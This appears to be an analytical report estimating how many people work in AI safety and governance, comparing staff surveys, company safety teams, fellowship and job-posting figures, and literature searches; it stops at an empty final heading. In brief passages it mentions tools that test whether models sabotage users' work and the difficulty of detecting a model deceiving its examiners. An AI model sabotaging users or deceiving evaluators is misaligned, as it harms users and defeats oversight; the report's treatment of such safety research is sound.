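Applying both assumptions to the 2025 list shows how much the estimates depend on which one is used. The second column of the table gives estimates made without back-dating: Benjamin Todd's recollection for 2017, a Vox article's figure for 2020, and McAleese's two surveys.

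| Year | Separate estimates | 2025 list, constant size | 2025 list, steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | 110 | 42 |
| 2020 | 50 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 277 | 386 | 186 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 604 |
| Annual growth, 2017–2025 | 46% | 24% | 40% |

The separate estimates are not a consistent series. They imply that the field grew more than fivefold between 2020 and 2022, which is unlikely, and most other estimates for 2022 were between 100 and 200. Part of the jump must come from McAleese's more careful search. Still, the figures for 2017 and 2020 are much closer to the steady-growth column than to the constant-size column, so growth of around 40% a year since 2017 is more believable than 24%.

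Any series reconstructed from a recent list also tends to omit organisations that have disappeared, which makes its early totals too low. For example, Encultured AI had two researchers in the 2022 survey but is missing from the 2025 list, even from its entries for closed organisations.

### Comparing the surveys directly

Comparing the two surveys avoids guessing at past staffing. An increase from 277 to 604 in three years is 30% a year, and the rounded figures of 300 and 600 give 26%. But the second list is much longer than the first, only partly because the field had grown.

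Matching the entries on the two lists shows where the 604 came from:

- 223 were at 17 organisations that McAleese had also listed in 2022.
- 238 were at organisations that opened in 2023 or later.
- 143 were at 20 organisations that already existed in 2022 but were not on that year's list, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

Some people in the last group were already doing safety research in 2022, but a simple comparison counts the whole group as new.

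The other important difference has the opposite effect. The 2022 total included 80 people who worked at none of the listed organisations, while the 2025 list includes almost no such people. Without them, the 2022 figure falls to 197. The staff of the 20 missing organisations then have to be added, but their number in 2022 is unknown. Growth was 45% a year if these organisations had no staff in 2022 (a starting figure of 197), 31% if they had half their present staff, and 21% if they already had all of it (a starting figure of 340).

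The organisations on the 2022 list grew only from 197 researchers to 223 in total, even though Anthropic grew from 15 to 40. Three of them had closed or stopped technical work. Estimates for others fell, including those for OpenAI (from 20 to 15) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (from 25 to 10). Some of these drops are probably due to McAleese guessing differently the second time. A researcher at the Berkeley center said that 10 was a major undercount and suggested about 18.

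### How many people the lists miss

The Berkeley researcher's more basic objection was that McAleese had counted only the people who work at AI safety organisations. Many others do safety research, some of them full-time, in university departments or companies that don't describe themselves that way. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who splits their time between testing new alignment methods and ordinary research on language models. The survey leaves that person out completely. In a 2024 reply to Vaipan on the Effective Altruism Forum, McAleese already suspected that safety research in universities was growing faster than the new organisations.

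The paper counts support this objection. Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025, more than two for every researcher on McAleese's list. Most papers have several authors, and many people on the list write mainly reports and blog posts, so researchers not on it probably wrote a large share of the papers. China is an obvious gap in the technical list, which has one Chinese research group, at Peking University, while Concordia AI names 28 key groups in the country.

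Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's past revisions. For 2016, the first survey had put the field at fewer than 50 technical researchers, and the second put it at more than 100. The reader argued that if every new survey finds people who had been in the field for years, the latest total is probably too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that the early figures had risen both because the list was longer and because the assumption about past staffing had changed.

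The change of assumption seems to explain nearly all of it. Assuming steady growth, the 2025 list implies only about 33 researchers in 2016, so the longer list did not raise that year's figure. The reader's conclusion may still be roughly right. Among organisations that existed by 2022 and are still active, those on the 2022 list employ only 61% of the current staff. If the 2025 list is equally incomplete, the true total is about 990, or 64% higher than McAleese's. The second search was more thorough, so it probably missed fewer organisations, but this calculation also leaves out everyone whose employer would never appear on such a list.

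80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, which is higher than McAleese's combined total of 1,100 technical and non-technical staff. It says McAleese's total may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi (2026) repeats the estimate of a few thousand in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. This estimate has a wider scope than McAleese's technical count because it includes governance and risks other than AI systems seeking power. Neither article shows a calculation, so the figure is best treated as an informed judgement.

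Classifying jobs instead of employers would be one way around the labelling problem. CSET has done this for AI development in general, using a machine-learning classifier to find these jobs in US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. A similar classifier for safety could find safety research jobs at banks or chip makers. But postings show how many people employers want to hire, and they would miss most PhD students and anyone hired for a job that wasn't advertised.

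### Safety teams at the AI companies

As of spring 2026 there was no reliable full count for that year, but newer figures exist for the largest companies. They come from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March Bloomberg column, as summarized in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. According to the summary, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Roughly 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

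McAleese's 2025 list has 85 researchers at the first three companies and omits xAI. Substituting Olson's figure would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890. Six months of hiring can't explain a gap that big, especially at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15 people. The two almost certainly counted different jobs. Mentat notes that Olson left "safety role" undefined, and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy and trust-and-safety work (which includes dealing with abusive users) are different occupations. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, estimated their size partly from their publications, and acknowledged that this might undercount fast-growing companies.

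Even insiders find it hard to decide who counts as a safety researcher. In 2024 a member of Google DeepMind's safety staff said that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible for its alignment and frontier safety teams, excluding people who worked on present-day safety and adversarial robustness. Under one fixed definition, the teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, and the staff member expected other definitions to give similar growth rates. If so, a team's growth is easier to measure than its size, as long as the definition stays the same.

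Since then the work has spread beyond those teams. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that in 2024 the company's main team on existential risk did much of the work on its framework for severe risks, and that two years later a very large number of teams across Google shared it. Counting only the original team would miss most of this expansion. *Google Deepmind*, an online profile of the company's safety research, lists seven groups, one of which does work ranging from making models resist jailbreaks to banning accounts. Anyone counting these people must decide which of them are safety researchers.

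A reorganisation can also change a count without changing what anybody does. Miao (苗, 2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, describes how OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team in September 2024, dissolved it in February 2026 and moved its six members to research and product teams. A count by team name would fall by six even if all of them still worked on safety. Counting by task would avoid this error, but outsiders can't easily find out what the six now work on.

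People also move between companies. Miao mentions Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning future systems and left in 2024 to build a similar team at Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing data from the firm Zeki, reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, though this figure covers all fields, not just safety. Some of the growth in one company's safety team may therefore come from people leaving another's.

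### Comparison with capabilities research

One reader of McAleese's 2025 survey estimated that the number of people working to make AI systems more powerful (capabilities research) was growing by 30% to 40% a year, and concluded that safety, growing by 21% a year, was falling behind. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, the more than tripling of Anthropic and DeepMind, and a doubling in the number of machine-learning papers roughly every two years.

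These figures imply very different growth rates. Papers that double every two years grow by 41% a year, while OpenAI's staff grew by 78% a year. The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and Palazzolo (2026) put it at around 3,000 in May 2026, which is growth of about 160% a year since the end of 2023. But these totals count all employees, including sales staff and lawyers, and a few young companies are not representative of AI research as a whole. The reader's 30% to 40% was a reasonable guess at a figure that nobody had measured.

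The comparison also used the wrong growth rate for safety. The 21% comes from the back-dated series, while directly comparing the two surveys gives a range of 21% to 45%. This evidence doesn't show which workforce was growing faster.

Safety staff probably became a smaller fraction of the workforce at the leading companies. McAleese's figures for Anthropic imply that its safety staff grew by 39% a year from 2022 to 2025, far more slowly than the company as a whole. The figures are guesses based largely on published work, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for safety staff to have grown as fast as the company. Much of a company's hiring may have gone into selling and running its products, so a smaller fraction does not by itself mean that it gave safety research a lower priority.

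### Headcount when AI does part of the research

McAleese counted people in order to estimate how much research the field could do. The 2022 survey supports this use of headcount with Lotka's law, a rule of thumb about how unevenly researchers publish:

Y = C / Xⁿ

Y is the number of people who publish X articles, C is the number who publish one, and n is a constant, usually about 2. McAleese found that n = 2.3 fitted the Alignment Forum best. If 80 people write one post in six months (C = 80), about 16 would write two and 6 would write three. Doubling C doubles each of these numbers, so twice as many researchers produce twice as many posts.

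This result holds only if newcomers are as productive as the people already in the field and each person's output stays constant. The second condition no longer holds, because AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do part of the research. Shah and Farquhar describe agents that compare two versions of a model and quickly show researchers how a safety technique has changed its behaviour. Several of their team's alignment projects have already used these agents. Another of the team's tools, Gram, automatically tests whether a model tends to sabotage its users' work, then looks for the cause of any misbehaviour it finds. According to *Google Deepmind*, one of the company's safety groups is an engineering team for automated alignment research.

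A simple formula shows what this does to a headcount:

research effort = people × (1 + a)

Here a is the amount of work that AI does for each researcher, in full-time equivalents. Suppose a field has 600 people and a is 0.2, so its research effort equals that of 720 people without AI. A year later it has 750 people and a has risen to 1, so its effort equals that of 1,500 people without AI. The headcount has grown by 25%, while the research effort has more than doubled.

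The value of a for safety research is unknown and must vary widely between tasks. Shah and Farquhar consider automated auditing very feasible but are unsure whether it matters for existential safety. Tests that would still work on a model trying to deceive its examiners would matter enormously but look extremely hard to build. If agents mostly speed up work like automated auditing, total effort could rise quickly while progress on the hardest problems still depends on the number of capable people working on them. For those problems, headcount remains a fairly good measure.

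Headcount has become a worse measure for comparing organisations. Ten researchers at a company with its own frontier models and plenty of computing power can run many more AI agents than ten at a university, but both groups count as 10 full-time equivalents. A survey comparing their research effort would also need to ask how much each group spends on computing.

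## Hiring, fellowships and the supply of new researchers

A headcount measures a stock, the number of people in the field on a given date. Hiring and training figures measure flows, the numbers who enter or leave over a period. One equation connects them:

headcount at end of year = headcount at start + people who joined − people who left

Flow figures are usually more recent than headcounts, because training programmes can report how many people they have just admitted. But each figure covers only one step of a career, such as applying to a fellowship (a funded, mentored programme lasting weeks or months that trains people to enter the field), winning a place, finishing, finding a job or later leaving the field. Leavers are the hardest to count, because people who change fields rarely announce it.

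### Job postings

80,000 Hours runs a job board for jobs that its staff think could help reduce the largest risks from AI. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) gives an average of 63 AI postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Monthly postings levelled off during 2024 and then reached a record in January 2025.

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers the board's AI safety and security listings from mid-March 2023 to early March 2026. The monthly averages imply that roughly 1,900 of these were posted by the end of 2024, which leaves about 1,800 for the last 14 months, or 125 a month. That is only a fifth more than in 2024. This estimate assumes that both analyses count the same kinds of posting.

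A rise in postings may not reflect an equal rise in jobs. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its staff have become better at finding jobs to list on its board. An employer may advertise the same job twice, or hire several people through one advertisement. Some listings only invite expressions of interest in future jobs. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?*, an older analysis of the board, found six of these among 72 research and engineering listings.

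The number of job postings can differ widely from headcount, as it does at the UK's AI Security Institute. Zurek found 215 postings from the institute in three years, 117 of them for jobs needing research skills. McAleese counted only 50 technical researchers there in September 2025. Some of the postings must have been for policy research, for replacing people who left, or for jobs that the institute advertised more than once or never filled.

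Sources also differ on how senior the jobs are. On the 80,000 Hours board, most posts are for people with one to nine years of experience. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) took 69 open roles directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6%, about four roles, were open to people early in their careers. Part of the difference is due to definitions, because the snapshot counts a role as open to people early in their careers only if its title includes a word such as "intern" or "junior", or its description specifies two years' experience or less.

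A snapshot also gives extra weight to posts that are slow to fill. Suppose an organisation hires one senior and one junior person a year, and the senior post stays open for six months and the junior post for one. On a random day, the senior post is six times as likely to be listed. But employers fill many senior posts without advertising them, which lowers the senior share in both sources.

### Fellowship places and applications

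MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which did not exist in 2018, is the largest and best-known technical fellowship. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The number of fellows per cohort therefore grew by about 29% a year. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and plans to have at least 100 fellows in each, according to its job advertisement *Program Talent Manager*.

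Many other programmes have opened. An April 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships that year, and perhaps several hundred more would finish governance fellowships. The estimate came without a list of programmes, so it is unclear how many places are full-time. This matters because SPAR, a remote programme that allows part-time work, took about 300 people in a single round in 2025, about three times as many as MATS.

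Applications have risen too. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 1,454 for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026. That is growth of 37% a year, but the latest rise may come from a change in procedure. In 2026 MATS switched to a central review, and the 2,210 appear to include everyone who submitted the first, general form. The 1,454 for 2025 include only people who completed every stage. MATS accepted about 7% of them, or 4.3% of everyone who began an application, so roughly 2,400 people began one that year. Counted the same way in both years, the pool may not have grown at all in 2026.

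Acceptance rates depend on which applicants are counted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 of them (5.7%) received offers. But mentors considered only the 804 who had passed the earlier stages, and 16% of those received offers. In summer 2022, the first time MATS took open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants.

Other programmes are similarly selective. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites acceptance rates of 3–10% at selective full-time programmes, about 20% at part-time remote ones, and 1.6% at the Anthropic Fellows Program. Pivotal, a fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. In the April 2026 estimate, many programmes accepted fewer than 3%, which is below Larkin's range.

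These acceptance rates make the number of would-be researchers look larger than it is, because one person can apply many times. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) documents one person's applications to several fellowships in the same season. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Suppose 5,000 people each apply to four programmes, which have 600 places between them. The programmes accept 3% of the 20,000 applications, but 12% of the people get a place.

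Averages also hide large differences within a programme. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five. Some fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite having many applicants.

The projects that fellowships offer show which subjects new researchers are likely to train in. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and tagged each entry by research theme. Garg regards each project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth studying. These lists are an early indicator because they appear before the fellows have written any papers. But they reflect what mentors want to supervise more than what applicants want to do, and a count of projects gives the same weight to one with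 249 applicants as to one with five.

### What fellows do next

A placement rate is the percentage of a programme's fellows who go on to work in the field. The published rates use several definitions.

| Programme and date | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, 2024 | Working full-time on AI safety within five months | 61% |
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | Working or interning on alignment or control, or researching alignment independently | 78% |
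| MATS, before summer 2026 | Alumni working directly on AI safety or security | about 80% |
| MATS, December 2026 | Pre-2026 alumni working on alignment, transparency or security | 75% |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | Fellows from past cohorts hired by Anthropic for full-time safety work | over 35% |

The 80% figure covers people who took part in MATS before 2025, and the 75% figure includes the 2025 cohorts. Either newer fellows have been less likely to find safety work, or some earlier fellows have left it. Some recent fellows may also need more time to find it.

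Working on AI safety does not always mean having a job. In the 2024 alumni survey, the 78% included 49% who were working or interning and 29% who were doing independent research. Others move between temporary positions. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. An extension may give researchers time to finish good work, but no employer has hired them yet.

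Surveys of alumni tend to overstate success because satisfied and successful people are more likely to reply. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 83% to 100% of respondents, depending on the cohort, reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that the 123 respondents were skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound.

Even an accurate placement rate does not show how many researchers a programme added to the field, because some of its fellows would have entered anyway. Of 105 people who moved into full-time safety work after an introductory course in 2022, 85 already had tentative plans to do so when they applied. The course may have helped them move sooner, but it probably changed the career plans of only a minority of the 105.

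### Do the fellowship and headcount figures agree?

Taken at face value, the fellowship figures do not match the field's estimated growth. If 2,250 people finish technical fellowships in 2026 and 80% take safety jobs, the field would gain 1,800 staff in one year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only about 1,100 people in the whole field, including governance. Growth of 21% to 45% a year would add 127 to 272 technical staff.

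The job postings make it unlikely that very fast growth explains this. The 80,000 Hours board lists about 125 posts a month, or 1,500 a year, at every level and including jobs in policy and operations. About 43% of the postings Zurek analysed asked for research skills, which suggests around 650 research posts a year. Employers also hire without advertising, but they would have to do so on a very large scale to hire 1,800 fellows as well as people from elsewhere.

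Repeat fellows account for a small part of the discrepancy. Of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine leading fellowships, 11% later attended another. Subtracting 11% from the 2,250 leaves about 2,000 people who finish their last fellowship in 2026.

A lower placement rate outside MATS could matter much more. MATS will have had roughly 300 fellows in 2026, so most of the 2,000 attended other programmes, many of them less selective. Around 80% of the alumni profiled from the nine fellowships also appeared to work on AI safety, but the compiler judged each case by eye, without a formal definition of safety work. The profiles also exclude most of the large part-time programmes. The table below assumes that 40% of fellows outside MATS go on to safety work. It then removes independent researchers, using the proportions from the 2024 MATS survey, because McAleese's list includes almost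 none of them.

| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Finish a technical fellowship in 2026 | 2,250 |
| Do not go on to another fellowship | 2,000 |
| Work on AI safety (75% of 300 from MATS, 40% of the other 1,700) | 905 |
| Work for an organisation instead of independently | 570 |

The 40% is a guess. With 20% the final figure would be about 350, and with 60% about 780. The figure for any single year would be lower if many students delay taking a job. In winter 2023–24, 48% of MATS fellows were still pursuing a degree, and many such fellows presumably return to university first. Because fellowships are growing, the students who take jobs in 2026 come from earlier, smaller cohorts.

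Undercounted staff can explain much of what remains. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and has hired over 35% of those from past cohorts. If past cohorts include most of the 200, it has hired around 70 former fellows for safety work. McAleese counted only 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in September 2025. Some of the 70 joined after that count, but the comparison suggests it was too low.

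If the technical field had 990 people in 2025 (the rough total after correcting for organisations that McAleese missed), and it grows by 45% a year while 10% of its staff leave, it would need about 545 newcomers, close to the 570 in the table. But these figures match only if nearly every newcomer came through a fellowship, so the average placement rate outside MATS may be lower than 40%, or the field may be larger than 990. Either way, the fellowship figures are compatible with fast but not extraordinary growth, provided that most fellows do not immediately become staff.

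### Why posts stay empty when hundreds apply

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on interviews with applicants and employers, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Yet organisations in the field leave posts unfilled for months.

A fast-growing field has few experienced people. If the number of researchers grows by 40% a year and nobody leaves, 49% of them will have been in the field for less than two years, and only 19% for more than five. Organisations can hire senior people from other fields, but those people still have to learn the subject.

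A shortage of senior researchers also limits how many juniors organisations can hire. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the main constraint on technical organisations was a lack of people who could supervise others. An organisation with ten senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for 30 juniors. If it already employs 28, it can hire only two more, however many people apply. More funding would not help much unless it could pay for more supervision.

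Organisations in this position look for people who need little supervision. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, reports that the hiring managers it talked to wanted people who could lead work independently. Organisations also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, because a bad hire would take up supervisors' limited time. Fellowships are useful to them partly as long work trials, but some of the people MATS interviewed thought three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently.

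Mentoring figures from MATS itself seem to contradict this account. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80. The number of mentors has also grown faster than the number of fellows, from one for every three fellows in winter 2023–24 to nearly one per fellow in summer 2026. So there is no general shortage of researchers willing to supervise someone.

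But mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing a researcher. A mentor works with the fellow for about three months, while MATS pays the stipend and provides a research manager. An employer has to pay and supervise a new researcher for years. Not every volunteer is a good mentor, and MATS chooses among them partly by asking experts which research directions are most promising. The figures do suggest that the number of fellowship places could grow faster than the number of jobs.

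A mismatch of skills is another reason. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though researchers are not the field's greatest shortage. The job postings partly support this. Only 8.6% of the 349 leadership posts that Zurek identified listed research skills, while 52% listed management. At the leading AI companies, more posts listed information security (49%) than research (37%). Research managers are especially hard to find. They do not have to be outstanding researchers, but few programmes train people for the role. Fellowships need managers too, and MATS's *Recruiting Lead* describes a plan for MATS to fill more than 40 posts in a year and double its staff.

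Some of the shortage may come from the way organisations hire. One hiring manager quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed immediately qualified to advance. A senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Eighteen of the 25 people interviewed for the article were trying to enter the field, and frustrated applicants are likely to blame the process. Employers also have an incentive to blame the applicants, though some candidates with impressive CVs did do poorly in work trials.

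These explanations suggest different remedies. If the limit is supervision, another fellowship for beginners will mostly add to the number of people waiting for jobs. Training managers or recruiting experienced people from other fields would help more. If employers are too cautious, they could hire more of the people who already apply. Data on how long posts stay open, by seniority and by number of qualified candidates, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

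AI may make it even harder for the field to absorb beginners. People at the organisations MATS interviewed said senior engineers got much more out of AI agents than juniors did, because juniors often accepted code with faults they didn't notice. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Experience would then be more valuable, but there would be fewer jobs in which to gain it.

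## Measuring AI governance research

The paper and job counts used so far measure AI governance research poorly. The conference tracker lists only 26 of its 2,328 safety papers under policy and governance, and another 8 under strategy and forecasting. Yet in McAleese's 2025 survey, about 500 of the field's 1,100 staff, or 45%, did non-technical work. Governance researchers publish mostly in law reviews, policy reports, working papers and government documents, and few have reason to send a paper to a machine-learning conference.

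No single database covers all of those places. Commercial indexes cover journals well, but they may omit reports that think tanks post on their own websites. Company papers can be missing too. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a free database of more than 240 million works, so they had to collect them from the company's website.

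### Searches for governance papers

Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica (2026), in *AI spring and its regulation discourse*, give the most useful yearly series. They searched Web of Science, a commercial index of scholarly literature, for papers with at least one term from each of four groups:

- AI, such as "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision-making"
- legal accountability, such as "liability" or "transparency"
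- public governance, such as "public sector" or "administrative law"
- institutions and international law, such as "European Union", "EU AI Act" or "OECD"

Of the 209 papers found, three appeared in 2018 and three in 2019. The number rose to nine in 2020, 19 in 2022, 26 in 2023, 45 in 2024 and 86 in 2025. That is average growth of 62% a year from 2018, or 57% a year from 2020.

Some of this growth comes from the choice of search terms. Papers from 2018 could not mention the "EU AI Act", which regulates AI systems according to their risk, because the European Commission only proposed it in April 2021. The EU finalised it in 2024. The search also misses any governance paper that doesn't mention one of the institutions in the search terms, such as a study of American export controls on chips. Debelak and colleagues acknowledge that their terms favour Europe and the West, and say the results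 represent only the formal, institutional part of the literature.

Some of the papers may not concern AI governance, since one of the seven keyword clusters is about advance directives and end-of-life decisions. The analysis covers all 209 papers that the search returned, so none seem to have been removed for irrelevance.

To check the result, Debelak and colleagues ran the same search in Scopus and found 298 papers. They conclude that the two databases support each other because output rises steeply in both. But from 2023 to 2025, the yearly number of papers grew by 82% a year in Web of Science (from 26 to 86) and by 218% a year in Scopus (from 16 to 162). They suggest that Scopus covers more conference proceedings and regional journals. Their yearly Scopus figures also add up to at least 25 fewer papers than the total of 298. The two searches are therefore much stronger evidence that output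 grew than of how fast it grew.

### Why the larger counts are larger

Other researchers have found many more papers with looser searches. In *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) searched Web of Science in October 2024 for records that mention AI together with "governance" or "regulation". They found about 6,000, or 2.7% of the more than 220,000 records on AI. Their count is nearly 29 times Debelak and colleagues' total from the same database, even though it stops more than a year earlier.

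"Regulation" is a poor search term because biologists write about gene regulation and psychologists about emotional regulation. Kim and colleagues narrowed their search to the kinds of AI system that the AI Act prohibits or treats as high-risk, which left 1,048 records. After reading the titles and abstracts, they discarded 490 of these, almost half, as having little relevance. Removing duplicates left 510 papers. If the same share of the original 6,000 passed this screening, there would be about 3,200 governance papers. But Kim and colleagues were judging relevance to particular uses of AI, so some of the discarded papers may have been about governance in general.

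Another large count comes from *Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* (2025), which starts from 3,957 Web of Science records that mention AI and either "government" or local or regional administration. Its literature review distinguishes governance *of* AI, meaning rules for its use, from governance *with* AI, meaning officials' use of AI to help make decisions. The search collects both, so a paper on how a city council uses chatbots to answer residents would count even if it had nothing to do with steering how companies build AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Governance* covers similar topics with a much smaller set of 263 English-language journal articles in Scopus from 2021 to 2025.

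In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex to compare 1,639 papers on what they call "AI law" with 1,015 papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities that match or exceed a human's. Both sets cover papers published from 1980 to 2025. They report that the literature on AI law is growing faster. In their methods section, they describe the "AI law" set only as relating to AI in legislation and don't give the search terms, so the count is difficult to repeat.

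Searching for the field by name finds far fewer documents. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, on both technical and governance subjects.

| Count | Database | What the search looked for | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debelak and colleagues | Web of Science | AI, accountability, public governance and a named institution or international law | 209 |
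| *Artificial Intelligence in Public Sector Governance* | Scopus | AI in public-sector governance | 263 |
| Debelak and colleagues | Scopus | Same as their first search | 298 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 608 |
| Koundouri and colleagues | OpenAlex | AI in legislation | 1,639 |
| *Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* | Web of Science | AI and government or local administration | 3,957 |
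| Kim and colleagues | Web of Science | AI and governance or regulation | about 6,000 |

Researchers also use the phrase "AI governance" to mean different things. Kim and colleagues quote a definition that covers the rules and tools with which an organisation controls its own use of AI. Strauss and colleagues define AI governance research as technical and applied research on safety and reliability. They count 1,178 such papers from five companies and six American universities, many of which would be classed as technical safety papers in other counts. Adding their figure to a count of legal scholarship would combine two fields.

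All the searches for governance papers give Broad counts and include a lot of work with little connection to advanced AI. Education and training was the largest subject in Kim and colleagues' study, with 186 papers. Governments had a similar focus. Koundouri and colleagues found that none of the official AI documents they examined from eleven countries addressed AGI. For a Narrow count, a person or language model would have to read each abstract and judge whether the paper concerned the most capable systems or catastrophic risks.

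### Law reviews and working papers

Keywords from law reviews give a rough idea of how common AI has become in legal scholarship. Scholastica, a platform that handles submissions to law reviews, ranked "artificial intelligence" tenth among the 25 most-used keywords for articles accepted in 2025. Scholastica also reported that in 2023 the keyword often appeared with "intellectual property" and "copyright". An article on who owns an AI-generated picture belongs to AI law, but only a very broad definition of AI governance would include it.

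AI help may inflate the number of legal articles more than the number of technical papers, because most legal articles need no experiments. *The Coming Law Review Shortage* argues that language models have cut the time needed to draft an article from months to days or weeks, and that a flood of submissions will follow. Leading law reviews already receive thousands of submissions each cycle, which student editors have to sort through.

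The effect on publication counts depends on where the articles go. At machine-learning conferences, the number of accepted papers rises with submissions. A law review publishes roughly the same number of articles each year, so more submissions mainly make it harder to get in. The number of published law review articles on AI is therefore fairly resistant to inflation, but it also hides growth in how much people write. Working paper counts are easier to inflate, since almost anyone can post a working paper. No count in the table comes from a direct search of SSRN, where many legal scholars post drafts.

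### Researchers who use the label

Counting people avoids some of these problems. McAleese found about 45 Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance" in 2022. By 2025 there were more than 300, which implies growth of at least 88% a year.

This is faster than the 65% annual growth in papers that Debelak and colleagues found in Web of Science over the same three years. Some of the new profiles must belong to people new to the subject. Others may belong to lawyers, political scientists or management scholars who already worked on technology and added a fashionable tag. Adding a tag takes a few seconds, and people have little reason to remove it when they move on to another subject, so the number of profiles can easily grow faster than the amount of research.

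The tag also misses people who prefer another label, such as "AI policy" or "responsible AI". *Responsible AI* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, uses the latter term for practices and "governance mechanisms" that make AI safe, fair and beneficial. The 300 profiles are evidence that many more researchers now identify with AI governance, but they don't show how much time any of them spends on it.

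### What the list of non-technical organisations contains

McAleese's surveys also count staff under the heading "non-technical AI safety". The first version of the 2025 survey lists 45 organisations with 489 FTE, and a later version lists 49 with 500. McAleese gave each organisation a single label. In the first version, the totals by label are 181 FTE for research (including 20 for forecasting), 223 for governance, 79 for advocacy and 6 for watchdog or whistleblower work.

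The governance label covers very different jobs. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, accounts for 50 of the 223, more than any other organisation on the list. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for another 25, and its American counterpart for 10. The table lists these three government offices separately.

| Type of work | FTE in 2025 | At organisations new since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
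| Research and forecasting | 181 | 32 |
| Governance, outside the three government offices | 138 | 26 |
| The three government offices | 85 | 85 |
| Advocacy | 79 | 46 |
| Watchdog and whistleblower work | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 489 | 195 |

The first two rows add up to 319 FTE, which is a reasonable starting point for counting governance researchers. Counting only the 181 with a research label would leave out GovAI, whose 40 FTE are labelled governance even though research is its main work. But the 319 also include 15 FTE at Open Philanthropy, a funder, and 20 at OpenAI and DeepMind, where governance staff may spend much of their time on company policy rather than research.

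The largest entry labelled as research is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, with 25 FTE. A researcher there objected that the centre covers a very broad range of ethics, governance and humanities subjects, and that perhaps only a quarter of its work is relevant to governing transformative AI. The researcher expected the same to be true of other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese agreed that the figure might be too high. Counting only a quarter of the staff at the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute would reduce the total from 319 to about 280.

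This objection depends on a Narrow definition. Someone who studies how hospitals should regulate diagnostic software does AI governance research in the ordinary sense, and a Broad count should include all 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre. It should also include many people missing from the list, which has no law faculties and omits Anthropic's policy staff. One reader pointed out that social scientists now produce a "gigantic literature" on AI governance. The list is probably somewhat too long for a Narrow count, but it is far too short for a Broad one.

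### How fast the research staff grew

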